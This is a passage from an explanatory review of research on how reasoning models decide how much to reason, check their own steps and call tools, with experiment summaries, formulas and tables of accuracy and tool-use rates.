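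An experiment gives better evidence that the early steps matter. A program had a 3-billion-parameter model write sixteen candidates for the next step and kept the one with the highest self-certainty. On 100 problems, doing this for only the first few steps produced most of the gain in accuracy, while doing it at every step lowered accuracy again. This fits the finding in *Thought Anchors* that planning sentences are important. But the program made the selection, so the result doesn't show that the model itself uses certainty to allocate effort. On the engineer's server, such a program could also do harm by discarding a doubt about payroll, because the model would probably be more certain of a comparison of two dates.

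### A skipped item traced through the network

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed that a model uses such information in a much simpler task. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. They showed it a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked, for example, for the letter inside every star. The model lists the letters from left to right, so it has to keep track of how far it has got.

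The model does this with attention heads, which fetch information from other tokens. After the model writes a letter, some heads link the letter to its panel. At the next comma, the activations encode a position, such as "done up to panel 4". The model then selects the nearest matching panel it hasn't used, usually the next one to the right, and "gaze heads" read the letter there.

Patching showed that the activations record the model's position in the sequence of panels, rather than a count of matches or the set of finished panels. In one run, the model had written the letters from panels 2 and 4. The researchers copied the activations at its last comma into a run that had written nothing and whose matching panels were 1, 2, 3 and 6. In 98.4 percent of cases, the model went to panel 6, the next match after panel 4. A count of two would have made it skip two matches and start at panel 3,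 while a record of panels 2 and 4 would have made it start at panel 1.

The model normally relies on this record. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked the comma from receiving information from the last letter, the model wrote the same letter again 67.8 percent of the time. Patching 64 attention heads at the last letter made the model continue a finished list in every case and stop an unfinished one in 96.8 percent of cases. Patching random heads had almost no effect.

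They then gave the model longer strips, with ten panels and seven matches. It listed 75.8 percent of them without an error, and its most common mistake was to skip a matching panel. They compared these skips with correct answers at the same place in the list:

| | Skips | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Heads link the last letter to its panel | 100% | 100% |
| A probe can read the last panel from the activations | 92.1% | 97.5% |
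| Gaze heads attend most to the correct next panel | 25.4% | 95.6% |
| A non-matching panel lies before the correct next one | 71.4% | 28.2% |

The model had therefore rarely lost its place. It chose the wrong next panel, and in 68.3 percent of skips the gaze heads were already on the panel whose letter it wrote instead. The researchers did not redirect the heads during a skip to see whether the missing letter would return, so this evidence is only observational. On shorter strips, redirecting the heads changed the next letter in 88.2 percent of cases, which makes the explanation plausible. The measurements also don't show whether the network had recognized the missed panel as a match. If it hadn't, the skip is more like a failure to draw an inference than a poor choice among known options.

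Bogdan and colleagues switched off attention heads in a reasoning model that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Accuracy fell more than when they switched off random heads, so the model relies on the information these heads retrieve. This is the closest experiment to a test of whether a reasoning model's internal signals affect how much it reasons, but it measured only accuracy. A direct test would change the signal for an important step or a correct answer, then count how many more steps and checks the model writes.

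## Whether skipped steps and checks cause wrong answers

A model that leaves out an important step may still answer correctly. Researchers have tested how often such omissions matter, but their experiments measure different things. For example, the model that found the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 by three divisions could end up missing steps in three ways. A researcher could delete the second division from the finished text and let the model continue from what remains, but the model can then simply redo the division. She could interrupt the model after the first division and make it answer at once, which stops it from writing any steps it still needs. Or the model could go from the first division to an answer on its own. Only the last case reflects the model's allocation policy, and researchers have studied it least.

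### Deleting steps from finished reasoning

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the opening steps of correct solutions to school arithmetic problems from the standard GSM8K set. In one problem, a 250-pound man wants to stay 20 percent below his weight bench's 1,000-pound limit. The full solution calculates that 20 percent is 200 pounds, subtracts this to get 800, and subtracts his weight to get 550. The shortened version gives only the first calculation, followed by "Therefore, the answer is:".

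Deleting steps lowered average accuracy from 95.2 to 93.0 percent. Nine of the 13 models lost nothing. Ministral 3B fell from 78 to 63 percent and Ministral 8B from 96 to 86. (Each test used 100 problems, so differences of two or three points could be chance.)

This experiment measures how well a model fills in deleted steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote out the missing calculations before it answered, while Ministral 3B guessed. If a model has to reconstruct a deleted step to get the right answer, the step was necessary. The steps also came from the dataset's solutions, which are much terser than a reasoning model's own writing.

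Wrong steps lowered accuracy far more than missing ones did. When Aravindan and Kejriwal altered the result of one calculation, average accuracy fell by 18 points, and Ministral 3B's fell from 80 to 22 percent. In one example, GPT-4o-mini received a solution that added 42 and 14 to get 54. The model halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. A model that continues from a text can often detect a missing step, but it has to check a wrong step to find the mistake.

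In a later study, *Rethinking LLM Reasoning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reason about MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With its own full reasoning, which averaged 3,529 tokens, the model answered 92.8 percent of the problems correctly. When they deleted each token of that reasoning with a probability of one half, it still answered 90.6 percent correctly.

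Repetition probably explains much of this. If a single-token number appears four times in the reasoning, at least one copy remains 94 percent of the time. Random deletion also leaves many of the sentences that state the final answer, which Nikankin and colleagues deliberately removed in their deletion experiment.

More importantly, the model wrote the full text before half of it was deleted, so the remaining half contains results that depended on the deleted half. Suppose the second division in the example is deleted but the third remains. The third shows that 147 divided by 21 leaves no remainder, so the model can read off the answer, but it divided by 21 only because the second division had produced that number.

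Jiang and colleagues infer that models don't need to generate their reasoning step by step. They trained a small network that computes a substitute for that reasoning in one pass. With the substitute, a 1.5B model limited to 1,024 tokens scored 68.5 percent on MATH-500, compared with 67.5 percent for ordinary reasoning under the same limit. But ordinary reasoning on these problems often takes several thousand tokens, so the substitute mostly matched reasoning that the limit had cut short.

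### Interrupting the reasoning

Overthinking means spending steps that don't improve the answer or that make it worse. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), Guan, Li and colleagues measured it by interrupting six open models on 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. They collected 16 chains of thought per question, cut each one about every 256 tokens, and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. They published the results as a benchmark called OTBench. For each chain they found the earliest cut with the highest accuracy and calculated

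overthinking ratio = 1 − (tokens before that cut / tokens in the whole chain)

accuracy degradation = accuracy at that cut − accuracy after the whole chain.

Suppose 14 of the 16 answers are right after 3,000 tokens of an 8,000-token chain, but only 12 are right at the end. The ratio is then 62.5 percent and the degradation is 12.5 points. On average, the ratio was 64.3 percent and the degradation was 9.0 points.

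These averages exaggerate the harm because they pick the best cut in hindsight. If a model has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly at each of 20 cuts in a chain, further reasoning neither helps nor hurts. But by luck, the best of the 20 cuts will show about 73 percent on average, and the formula will give a degradation of 23 points. The bias is smaller when the model is almost always right or almost always wrong. Guan and colleagues found that the average degradation was 11.1 points with four answers per cut, 9.3 with twelve and 9.0 with sixteen, so it might fall further with more. The ratio is also misleading when the model never answers a question correctly, because every cut ties at zero, the earliest is chosen as the best, and the whole chain counts as overthinking.

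Another of their calculations is less affected by luck because it pools the 256 answers to each question. Choosing perfectly, for each question, between reasoning in full and answering without reasoning would give an accuracy of about 73 percent, against 72.3 percent for always reasoning in full. So these models would do better without reasoning on hardly any questions. Choosing the best token limit for each question would raise accuracy to about 76 percent, which suggests that reasoning sometimes runs too long and spoils an answer. But most steps late in a chain of reasoning leave accuracy unchanged, so they waste tokens without causing errors.

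Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, made models reason for a set number of tokens. If a model tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait", and when it reached the set number, they made it answer. They tested budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens on 60 problems from AIME, the school mathematics competition. For a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, they report that beyond about 7,000 tokens, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

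That result is hard to square with the model's scores:

| Budget in tokens | Accuracy on AIME |
|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% |

Zhou and colleagues count 61 changes from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. That should leave the model with 18 fewer right answers out of 60, but its accuracy rose by about a point. The scores, which are easier to interpret than the counts, show a large gain up to 8,000 tokens, little change after that, and a final drop of about half a problem.

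However, answers do sometimes get worse with more reasoning. In one case, the model had the correct answer of 220 at 4,000 tokens, then said it had "overcounted" and changed the answer to 198. Zhou and colleagues read 80 such cases and found that in 54 the model had explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. More reasoning began to make answers worse much sooner on easy problems. On MATH-500, the best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest of five levels and 7,500 for the hardest.

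### When reasoning leaves no room for the answer

In both of these experiments, the model could still write an answer after the interruption. In practice, many limits cover the reasoning and the answer together, so OpenAI warns that a model may run out of tokens before it starts to answer. *The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this lowers accuracy. With a total limit of 512 tokens on GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 56.9 percent when it reasoned first and 93.1 percent when it answered directly.

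They explain the lower score with a simple formula. Let F be the share of chains that finish within the limit. Then

accuracy = F × (accuracy when the chain finishes) + (1 − F) × (accuracy when the limit cuts it off).

With a limit of 512 tokens, 37.4 percent of the chains finished, and 99.0 percent of those gave the right answer. Only 31.8 percent of the unfinished chains did, even though a program searched their text for a likely answer. Overall accuracy was therefore 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 56.9 percent. If those two accuracies stayed the same at higher limits, reasoning would catch up with direct answers once 91 percent of chains finished. It caught up at a limit of 2,048 tokens, where it used an average of 744 tokens, compared with 153 for a direct answer.

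Short chains tend to come from easy problems, so the 99 percent doesn't show that the other chains would have been right if they had finished. But the model could answer most of these questions directly. The limit mostly stopped it from writing down a result, so the low score is weak evidence about its ability to draw the necessary inferences.

Reasoning needs a higher token limit on harder problems. On MATH-500, it still scored lower than direct answers at 2,048 tokens (54.8 percent against 68.4 percent), but it reached 71.0 percent at 4,096. Nie and colleagues raised this to 74.0 percent by answering easy problems directly and reasoning on the others. When the reasoning ran out of tokens, a separate step wrote an answer from the unfinished text. The improvement supports their explanation, since the unfinished reasoning often contained enough to answer the question. A customer with a tight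 limit may therefore get better answers by reducing reasoning, if the model allows it.

### Giving up on a good idea

Underthinking means stopping, or abandoning a line of reasoning, before it has yielded what it could. This is closer to a model skipping steps by itself than deletion or interruption is. In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) identified places where a model changed direction by looking for phrases such as "alternatively" and for high uncertainty about the next token on both sides of a break between steps.

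They then gave the model the question and one of the lines of reasoning it had abandoned, and made words such as "wait" and "but" almost impossible to produce, so that it followed that line to an answer. If the answer was right, they trained the model to prefer this continuation to what it had originally written next. This is what happened on four tests of mathematics and programming:

| Model size | Change in tokens | Change in accuracy |
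|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | −30.0% | +1.9 points |
| 8B | −34.5% | +4.0 points |
| 14B | −19.3% | +2.3 points |
| 32B | −20.4% | +2.9 points |

The models had been writing too much and still not following their good ideas far enough. A model can therefore overthink and underthink in the same chain, and the chain's length won't reveal it. The training problems were all mathematical, but accuracy on the programming test also rose by between 2.9 and 11.4 points.

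It is less certain that the abandoned lines caused the errors. Every continuation that Peng and colleagues rewarded ended in a right answer, so the models may have improved partly because they trained on correct solutions. A right answer also doesn't prove that a line was promising, because the model might recover from a poor start on an easy problem.

When Hou and colleagues used a cut-off to train models to write less, QwQ-32B lost some accuracy and a 1.5B model did not. This adds a little evidence about the steps that models learn to leave out, since only the larger model seems to have dropped useful ones.

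### Checks that only confirm

Reasoning models often check their own work. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label the steps four models wrote while solving mathematics problems. In many cases, about a third or more of the steps were comments on the model's own reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, between 40 and 58 percent of these comments were rechecks, which test an earlier result, and 85 to 95 percent of the rechecks merely confirmed it.

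Models also spend more effort checking answers that are less likely to be wrong. *First Try Matters* (2025) compares eight reasoning models on problem sets of varying difficulty. On the easier sets, the models reached a candidate answer sooner and then spent more effort reconsidering it than they did on the harder sets.

Preventing models from checking their work lowers accuracy. Long and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect the start of a recheck, then inserted a sentence stating that the result "does not require further checking". Doing this at every detected recheck cut reasoning length by 11 to 13 percent and average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points, depending on the model. They also cite a more drastic test from *First Try Matters*, which stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as it had a candidate answer. This cut token use by 30 percent and lowered accuracy from 84.7 to 80.9 percent.

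A check can be worth making even if it usually confirms the result. Querying the scheduler, for example, was worth two minutes even though there was only a 5 percent chance of a live job. With every recheck prevented, Qwen3-8B used about 1,290 fewer tokens per problem but got 1.4 fewer answers right per hundred problems, so each extra right answer took about 93,000 tokens of checking. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, those tokens would cost a little under four dollars, which is cheap for getting a payroll right, though expensive for a homework exercise.

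It is better to prevent only the checks that are unlikely to find an error. Long and colleagues collected 10,000 earlier rechecks and recorded whether each had found an error. When the model began a new recheck, a program looked up the 30 most similar cases and stopped the recheck if more than 80 percent of them had been unnecessary. Reasoning became 8 to 9 percent shorter. Average accuracy barely changed, rising by about half a point in two models and falling by 0.9 points in the third. About 30 percent of the rechecks in this collection had been necessary, compared with the usual estimate of 5 to 15 percent, so the estimated share of wasted checks depends heavily on which checks are counted.

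*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave a lower probability to the first word of a reflection when the reflection confirmed what they had already written. A cruder method based on this finding, blocking the word "wait" whenever its probability was low, shortened the output of five models by 8 to 19 percent with almost the same accuracy. This fits the evidence from probes that a network's activity carries some information about which steps matter.

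### Corrections and errors inside a chain

Experiments that stop a check and score the final answer don't show how checks affect individual steps. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,260 chains of thought into diagrams that link each step to the earlier steps it builds on. The chains came from five models, three of them reasoning models, and covered mathematics, science and debating topics. Other language models drew the links and judged whether each step was correct.

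The reasoning models checked a step within the next few lines about 19 times per chain, and returned to a complete answer about six times. When a local check led to an explicit correction, 64 percent of the original steps were already correct, so most of the statements the models "corrected" had been right. The corrections still helped overall. They raised the share of correct steps to 84 percent, and 20 percent of the corrected steps contributed to a right final answer, compared with 5 percent of the originals.

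Most of the wrong steps that reasoning models wrote did not lead to a wrong answer. Of these steps, 79.6 percent had no link to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. Another 6.0 percent contributed to an answer that was still right, and 14.4 percent led to a wrong one. Checking a randomly chosen step is therefore unlikely to change the answer, even if the check finds an error.

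The true share of harmless errors may be lower. The program that drew the links scored only 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 when compared with human annotators, and an error that did affect the answer could look harmless whenever the program missed a link. The links also show only how the text presents its argument. Lee and colleagues compared them with measurements of how much each step influenced later ones inside the network, and the links matched those measurements little better than linking each step to its nearest neighbors would have.

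### How good a check has to be

A model that corrects itself makes two kinds of mistake: it accepts wrong steps and rejects right ones. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, worked out when checking is still worthwhile. In their simplest model, a problem takes n steps. The reasoner proposes a step, checks it, and tries again if the check rejects it. Let

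- μ be the probability that a proposed step is right,
- e₊ the probability that the check accepts a wrong step, and
- e₋ the probability that it rejects a right one.

A step that passes the check is then right with probability

μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊].

This is higher than μ exactly when e₊ + e₋ is less than 1, meaning that the check passes right steps more often than wrong ones. So with unlimited attempts, even a poor check helps, as long as it does better than a coin toss, for which e₊ + e₋ is exactly 1.

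With a limited number of attempts, the kind of mistake matters a great deal. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the reasoner gets each one right 90 percent of the time. These are its chances of solving the problem:

| | Unlimited attempts | At most 12 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 35% | 35% |
| Lenient check: accepts 40% of wrong steps, rejects 10% of right ones | 62% | 45% |
| Strict check: accepts 10% of wrong steps, rejects 40% of right ones | 83% | 4% |

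The strict check gives the best result if the reasoner can keep trying. But if the reasoner has only twelve attempts, the check rejects so many correct steps that the reasoner almost never finishes. Yu and colleagues show that a successful run takes an average of n / [(1 − μ)e₊ + μ(1 − e₋)] attempts, which is about 12 for the lenient check and 18 for the strict one.

All this assumes that a new attempt is as likely to be right as the last. Real models often repeat their mistakes, and Yu and colleagues find that the check must then meet a stricter standard. They also tested the theory on tiny networks, with 1 to 16 million parameters, that learned to multiply integers and solve Sudoku puzzles. Checking generally helped unless the network rejected too many right steps. Further training with a reward for correct multiplication made the networks more lenient rather than better at checking, so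 they rejected fewer right steps but accepted more wrong ones. This is expected when training allows only a limited number of attempts. If large models respond the same way, a model that checks often may have learned to approve nearly everything.

### Where skipping does harm

How much a model loses by skipping its reasoning depends mainly on the task. Guan and colleagues made their six models answer without a chain of thought and also let them reason in full:

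| Task | No chain of thought | Full chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 69% | 95% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science, multiple choice) | 37% | 63% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26% | 62% |
| AIME | 13% | 67% |

The models could still show some working in their answers, so leaving out every step would probably do more harm than this. On school arithmetic, by contrast, Qwen3-8B did just as well with short direct answers. Skipping steps is riskiest when a problem needs a long series of steps that each depend on earlier ones, because the network can't complete them without writing them down.

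Model size has less consistent effects. The two models that lost the most when Aravindan and Kejriwal deleted steps were small, but the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 lost nothing. Nie and colleagues report that larger models lose more under a tight token limit because they write longer chains. At 512 tokens, reasoning lowered their 27B model's score by 77 points and their 8B model's by 36. But their 9B model, from the same newer series as the 27B, lost 78 points, so the series may matter more than the size. Among the three DeepSeek models that Guan and colleagues tested, a full chain of thought added 17 points at 7B, 25 at 14B and 27 at 32B. Larger models may be better at filling a gap in someone else's solution but still lose more when they skip their own reasoning.

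Skipping a single step is harmful when later steps use its result and the text doesn't give that result anywhere else. Skipping a fourth check of the same sum, or a check on an approach the model has already dropped, seldom matters. Skipping a check is also riskier when an error is hard to notice. In Sudoku, a wrong entry sooner or later breaks a rule, so a solver can notice it and go back. In multiplication, a wrong partial product looks like any other number, and a solver can find it only by calculating it again.

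Nearly all these experiments score a single known answer. *ReasoningFlow* also judges individual steps, but only those the model wrote. None of the experiments would detect a model's failure to notice something nobody asked about, such as the stopped backup in the engineer's folder. Checking a question's premises, such as whether an old file is out of use, would also seem unnecessary if every test question had sound premises.

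## When a tool call is worth its cost

The engineer's agent can't find out whether a payroll job reads the tax table by reasoning about it longer; it has to query the scheduler. Models tend to make too many tool calls, but they also skip some that they need, and when told to make fewer, they drop useful calls along with useless ones.

### What a tool call adds

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, list six things that tools provide and language models lack: live data, private data, more data than a model can read at once, exact computation, unusual media such as 3D models, and the ability to change the outside world. Computation differs from the others because a model can multiply two large numbers in writing if it takes enough steps, though a calculator does it more reliably and with less compute. But a model can't produce live or private data by writing more steps,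 and the scheduler holds both.

A call also has a price of its own. In a survey, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Agents*, put the cost of a plain language model at α × N, where N is the number of tokens and α the cost of each. For an agent they write

cost ≈ α × N + cost of tools + cost of memory + cost of retries,

leaving out any term for something the agent doesn't use. The terms aren't independent, since a failed call may lead to a retry.

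Finally, a call can act on the world. If it deletes a file, the agent can't undo that by thinking again, as it could with a bad idea. The formula for the value of computation covers calls that only fetch information. A call that deletes something is instead one of the actions the formula compares, so any damage it does lowers that action's value.

People often object to extra calls. *OverAct* (2026) took 100 runs in which an agent had made more calls than the request required, and asked people whether they would have wanted each extra call. They didn't want 71.2 percent of these calls, were neutral about 17.0 percent, and wanted 11.8 percent. They rejected extra calls most often when the request was precise. A measure that treats every call beyond the bare request as waste would misclassify the calls people wanted, and could also misclassify the query to the scheduler.

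### Need, gain and cost

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, give a framework for judging single calls. They have a model answer each question twice, once without the tool and once with an instruction to use it, and score both answers from 0 to 1. They then ask three things about the call:

- *Need.* Does the model's score without the tool fall below an acceptable level?
- *Gain.* How much higher is the score with the tool than without it? This can be negative.
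- *Cost.* Is the expected gain worth more than the price of the call? If the model may make only K calls, the best choice is the K calls with the largest positive gains.

A tool call can raise a model's score by no more than the gap between its score without the tool and a perfect score. A model that scores 0.9 out of 1 without the tool can gain at most 0.1. A model that scores much lower may still gain nothing, because the tool may return nothing relevant or the model may misuse what it returns.

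Suppose the engineer wants four answers from her agent and allows it two calls. These are the chances that it gets each answer right:

| Question and tool | Without the call | With the call | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of the forty files (calculator) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Does a live job read the tax table? (scheduler) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Meaning of an error code from a discontinued program (web search) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
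| Current price of a larger disk (web search) | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Without any calls, the agent would answer 1.85 questions correctly on average. The best use of two calls is to look up the disk price and the scheduler, which raises the average to 2.90. Looking up the error code and the disk price, the two answers the agent is least likely to get right on its own, would raise it to 2.55. Using both calls on the first two questions in the list would raise it to 2.35.

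This ranking treats all four answers as equally important. Suppose instead that a wrong answer about the live job wastes 200 minutes of the engineer's time and any other wrong answer wastes five. The scheduler query is then worth 90 minutes, the disk price 3, the error code 0.5 and the total size 0.25. The best two calls are the same, but the scheduler query now comes first by a wide margin. If each call also takes two minutes of her time, looking up the error code and the total size isn't worthwhile even if she removes the limit.

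### Search engines and calculators

Wu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and six open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. For web search, they used 500 requests to describe a person, place or thing mentioned in real ChatGPT conversations, 500 questions based on real user requests, and 314 short factual questions. For the calculator, they used 1,319 word problems with large numbers and two sets of 1,000 multiplications. These are some of the results on the descriptions. The score is the share of an answer's claims that another model judged correct, and the percentages are the share of requests on which the model searched.

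| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Decides for itself | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

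Mistral never searched and Llama always did, although the best policy for each was to search a little over half the time. Qwen searched about as often as it should have, but often on the wrong questions. The last column, which Wu and colleagues call an upper bound, is probably too high because it uses the better of two scores on every question, and some of the difference between them is luck. Picking the best place to interrupt a chain of thought exaggerates overthinking for the same reason.

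Searching can make an answer worse. Without search, GPT-OSS-120B scored low or middling on 350 of the 500 descriptions, and searching moved 44 percent of those to a higher band. Searching also moved 32 percent of the 150 descriptions that had scored high to a lower band. When asked about "Sky Blue" without search, the model described the color and got every claim right. An answer written from search results described an English football club and an American women's team instead, and scored 0.58.

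The calculator results varied even more. GPT-5.5 got 99 percent of the ordinary multiplications right without the calculator but used it on 66 percent. The calculator raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 11 to 100 percent on squaring numbers of up to forty digits. On the word problems, it lowered the scores of all six open models, and Mistral's fell from 52 to 28 percent. The models had at most 512 tokens for each response and saw only short extracts from search results, so the gains might be larger with more tokens and longer extracts.

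Models were also poor at keeping to a budget. Wu and colleagues told them the price of a call, the total budget and how many calls they had left, and most still made too many. When the models had to calculate the number of remaining calls themselves, none controlled their spending. Their calls also poorly matched the ideal allocation, which puts calls where they help most. This comparison is rather harsh, because the ideal allocation is calculated from the gains on all the questions, while a model has to decide on each question before it sees the next.

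To improve these choices, Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier for each open model to predict need from the model's last-layer activations, and used it to decide when to call a tool. With searches limited to 40 percent of the descriptions, this raised five models' scores by 0.02 to 0.05 and left the sixth unchanged. But on the word problems, Mistral's calculator use rose from 5 to 43 percent, and its score fell from 0.51 to 0.43. The classifier can detect that a problem is too hard for Mistral, but not that Mistral will do even worse with a calculator. Classifiers trained to predict gain were less reliable, since gain also depends on what the tool will return.

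### Prompts that remove the wrong calls

The simplest way to reduce tool calls is to ask the model to make fewer. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested this on six Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main test has 2,250 tasks that involve calculating, recalling facts or tracing a procedure such as a short program. A third of the tasks are easy, such as adding 20 and 20. The hard ones include trillion-scale arithmetic and questions about invented events, which no model could answer from memory.

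With no instruction about how often to use tools, the models made between 2,100 and 4,400 calls each. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks alone. Asking the models to use tools "only if necessary" changed very little. A stronger prompt, which called tools expensive and asked the models to use them sparingly, did reduce calls. Sun and colleagues measured what this did to accuracy:

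accuracy lost per saved call = fall in accuracy / fall in the average number of calls per task.

On tasks of medium difficulty, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 20.7 percentage points while it made 0.86 fewer calls per task, a loss of 24.1 points per call avoided. The loss per call was 17.3 points on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones. The prompt had removed calls that the model needed. Llama-3.3-70B was an exception. It became slightly more accurate on easy and medium tasks when it made fewer calls, and lost only 0.5 points per call avoided on hard ones.

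Telling the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before deciding helped a little on easy tasks, where Qwen3-14B lost 6.6 points per saved call instead of 14.9. It still lost 34.7 on hard tasks. Both Llama models did far worse with this instruction because they wrote that they would call a tool and then never produced a valid call. Llama-3.3-70B's overall accuracy fell from 83.1 to 47.9 percent.

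### Reading the need for a tool

Sun and colleagues then tested whether a model's activations could be used to predict that it needed a tool. They had each model attempt 900 training tasks without tools and labeled the ones it failed as needing a tool. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a linear probe to predict the labels from them. On new tasks, the probe ranked a random task that needed a tool above a random one that didn't 89 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the model.

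Sun and colleagues used the probe to choose the first sentence of the model's response. If the probe predicted that no tool was needed, the response began "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it began "I need to use a tool for this question." The model then continued the response and could still do the opposite. Across the six models, this removed 38 percent of calls and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Asking the models to use tools sparingly had removed almost as many calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. The Llama models only partly followed the added sentence, so Sun and colleagues also tried starting the answer or the tool call itself, which worked better for those models.

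The paper's title goes further than this evidence. A probe could predict failure from the length of the numbers in a multiplication, even if nothing in the network represents the model's own limits. The probe also worked on types of task missing from its training, as long as they belonged to the same category. That makes it more useful, but doesn't rule out that it relies on the length of the numbers, since larger numbers make many kinds of calculation harder.

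In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. In the last layers, just before the model starts its response, the two probes' directions in the activations are nearly perpendicular, so a change along one barely affects the other. In most of the mistaken choices, the first probe predicted the need correctly, but the model's choice didn't match it. Need was harder to predict for factual questions than for arithmetic, so this result is more secure for arithmetic.

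### A built-in bias toward calling

A second paper called *To Call or Not to Call*, by Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), proposes that models start with a bias toward calling tools, which could explain why a model calls one when its activations suggest that it doesn't need to. The paper studies six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on requests that sometimes lack a necessary detail. In one example, a user asks for music on Spotify without naming a song, and the model makes the call instead of asking which song to play.

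They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked out features that were more active before the model made a call and others that were more active before it asked the user for information. Let m be the average activation of the first group minus that of the second. They fitted the formula

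probability of a call = 1 / (1 + e^−(βm + β₀)).

β₀ was positive in all six models, whereas it would be zero if only the balance of features mattered. With β₀ at zero, a model would call a tool half the time when the two groups of features were equally active (m = 0). Qwen3.5-4B, with β of about 4.0 and β₀ of about 2.1, did so 89 percent of the time, and its rate fell to half only when m fell to −0.53.

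Shi and colleagues then steered the models so as to lower m by β₀/β and cancel the bias:

| Model | Right when a call is needed | Right when it isn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.0% → 91.8% | 37.8% → 51.1% | 69.8% → 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5% → 91.7% | 37.6% → 54.6% | 69.9% → 75.0% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 91.7% → 86.7% | 34.7% → 45.9% | 66.0% → 68.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 92.0% → 89.9% | 41.7% → 45.8% | 69.3% → 70.1% |
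| Gemma-3-1B | 98.6% → 89.8% | 2.3% → 9.4% | 55.2% → 53.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.2% → 99.2% | 5.6% → 5.6% | 57.1% → 57.0% |

Steering helped four models but failed on the two Gemma models, whose features barely distinguished correct calls from mistaken ones. Prompting the models to ask the user first when details were missing had a much larger but less selective effect. It raised Ministral-3-8B's accuracy from 41.7 to 87.1 percent when no call was needed, but lowered it from 92.0 to 35.9 percent when a call was needed.

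Showing that a separate bias exists is harder than showing that steering is useful. The two groups contain different features, and equal average activation needn't mean equally strong evidence, so an unbiased model's even point could still differ from zero. Shi and colleagues varied how they trained the autoencoder, and the even point stayed below zero in 34 of 36 settings, which makes it less likely that the result is an accident of measurement.

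They also found the bias in a version of Qwen3.5-4B that had only its initial training, so later training in tool use can't be the whole cause, though it may add to the problem. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found much higher tool use in models trained by reinforcement learning with checkable answers, but the models it compared may also differ in other ways.

### Too many calls and too few

A bias toward calling tools can't explain every mistake. Cheng and colleagues tested four small models and counted each model as needing a tool for a question if it answered incorrectly at least once in ten attempts without one. By this standard, the models made the wrong choice about whether to call a tool on 26.5 to 54.0 percent of 4,000 arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 percent of 817 factual questions. On the arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B made unneeded calls 38.2 percent of the time and skipped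 needed ones only 3.5 percent of the time, while Llama-3.2-3B skipped needed calls 39.0 percent of the time and made unneeded ones 15.0 percent of the time. On the factual questions, Qwen3-8B skipped needed calls more often than it made unneeded ones.

The standard is strict. If a model is right nine times in ten, a call can raise its chance of a correct answer by at most ten percentage points, so skipping the call may be sensible if it uses a lot of resources. Some choices counted as wrong under this standard would therefore be right if it included resource use.

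Li and colleagues built a benchmark, KAware, to measure both kinds of mistake under the same conditions. It has 310 tasks that require outside tools, 398 that a model should be able to do alone, such as translating or summarizing, and 368 that mix the two. They first asked 18 models which tools each task needed, then let the models work on it freely. They scored each set of tools by

overlap = tools in both the chosen and the correct set / tools in either set,

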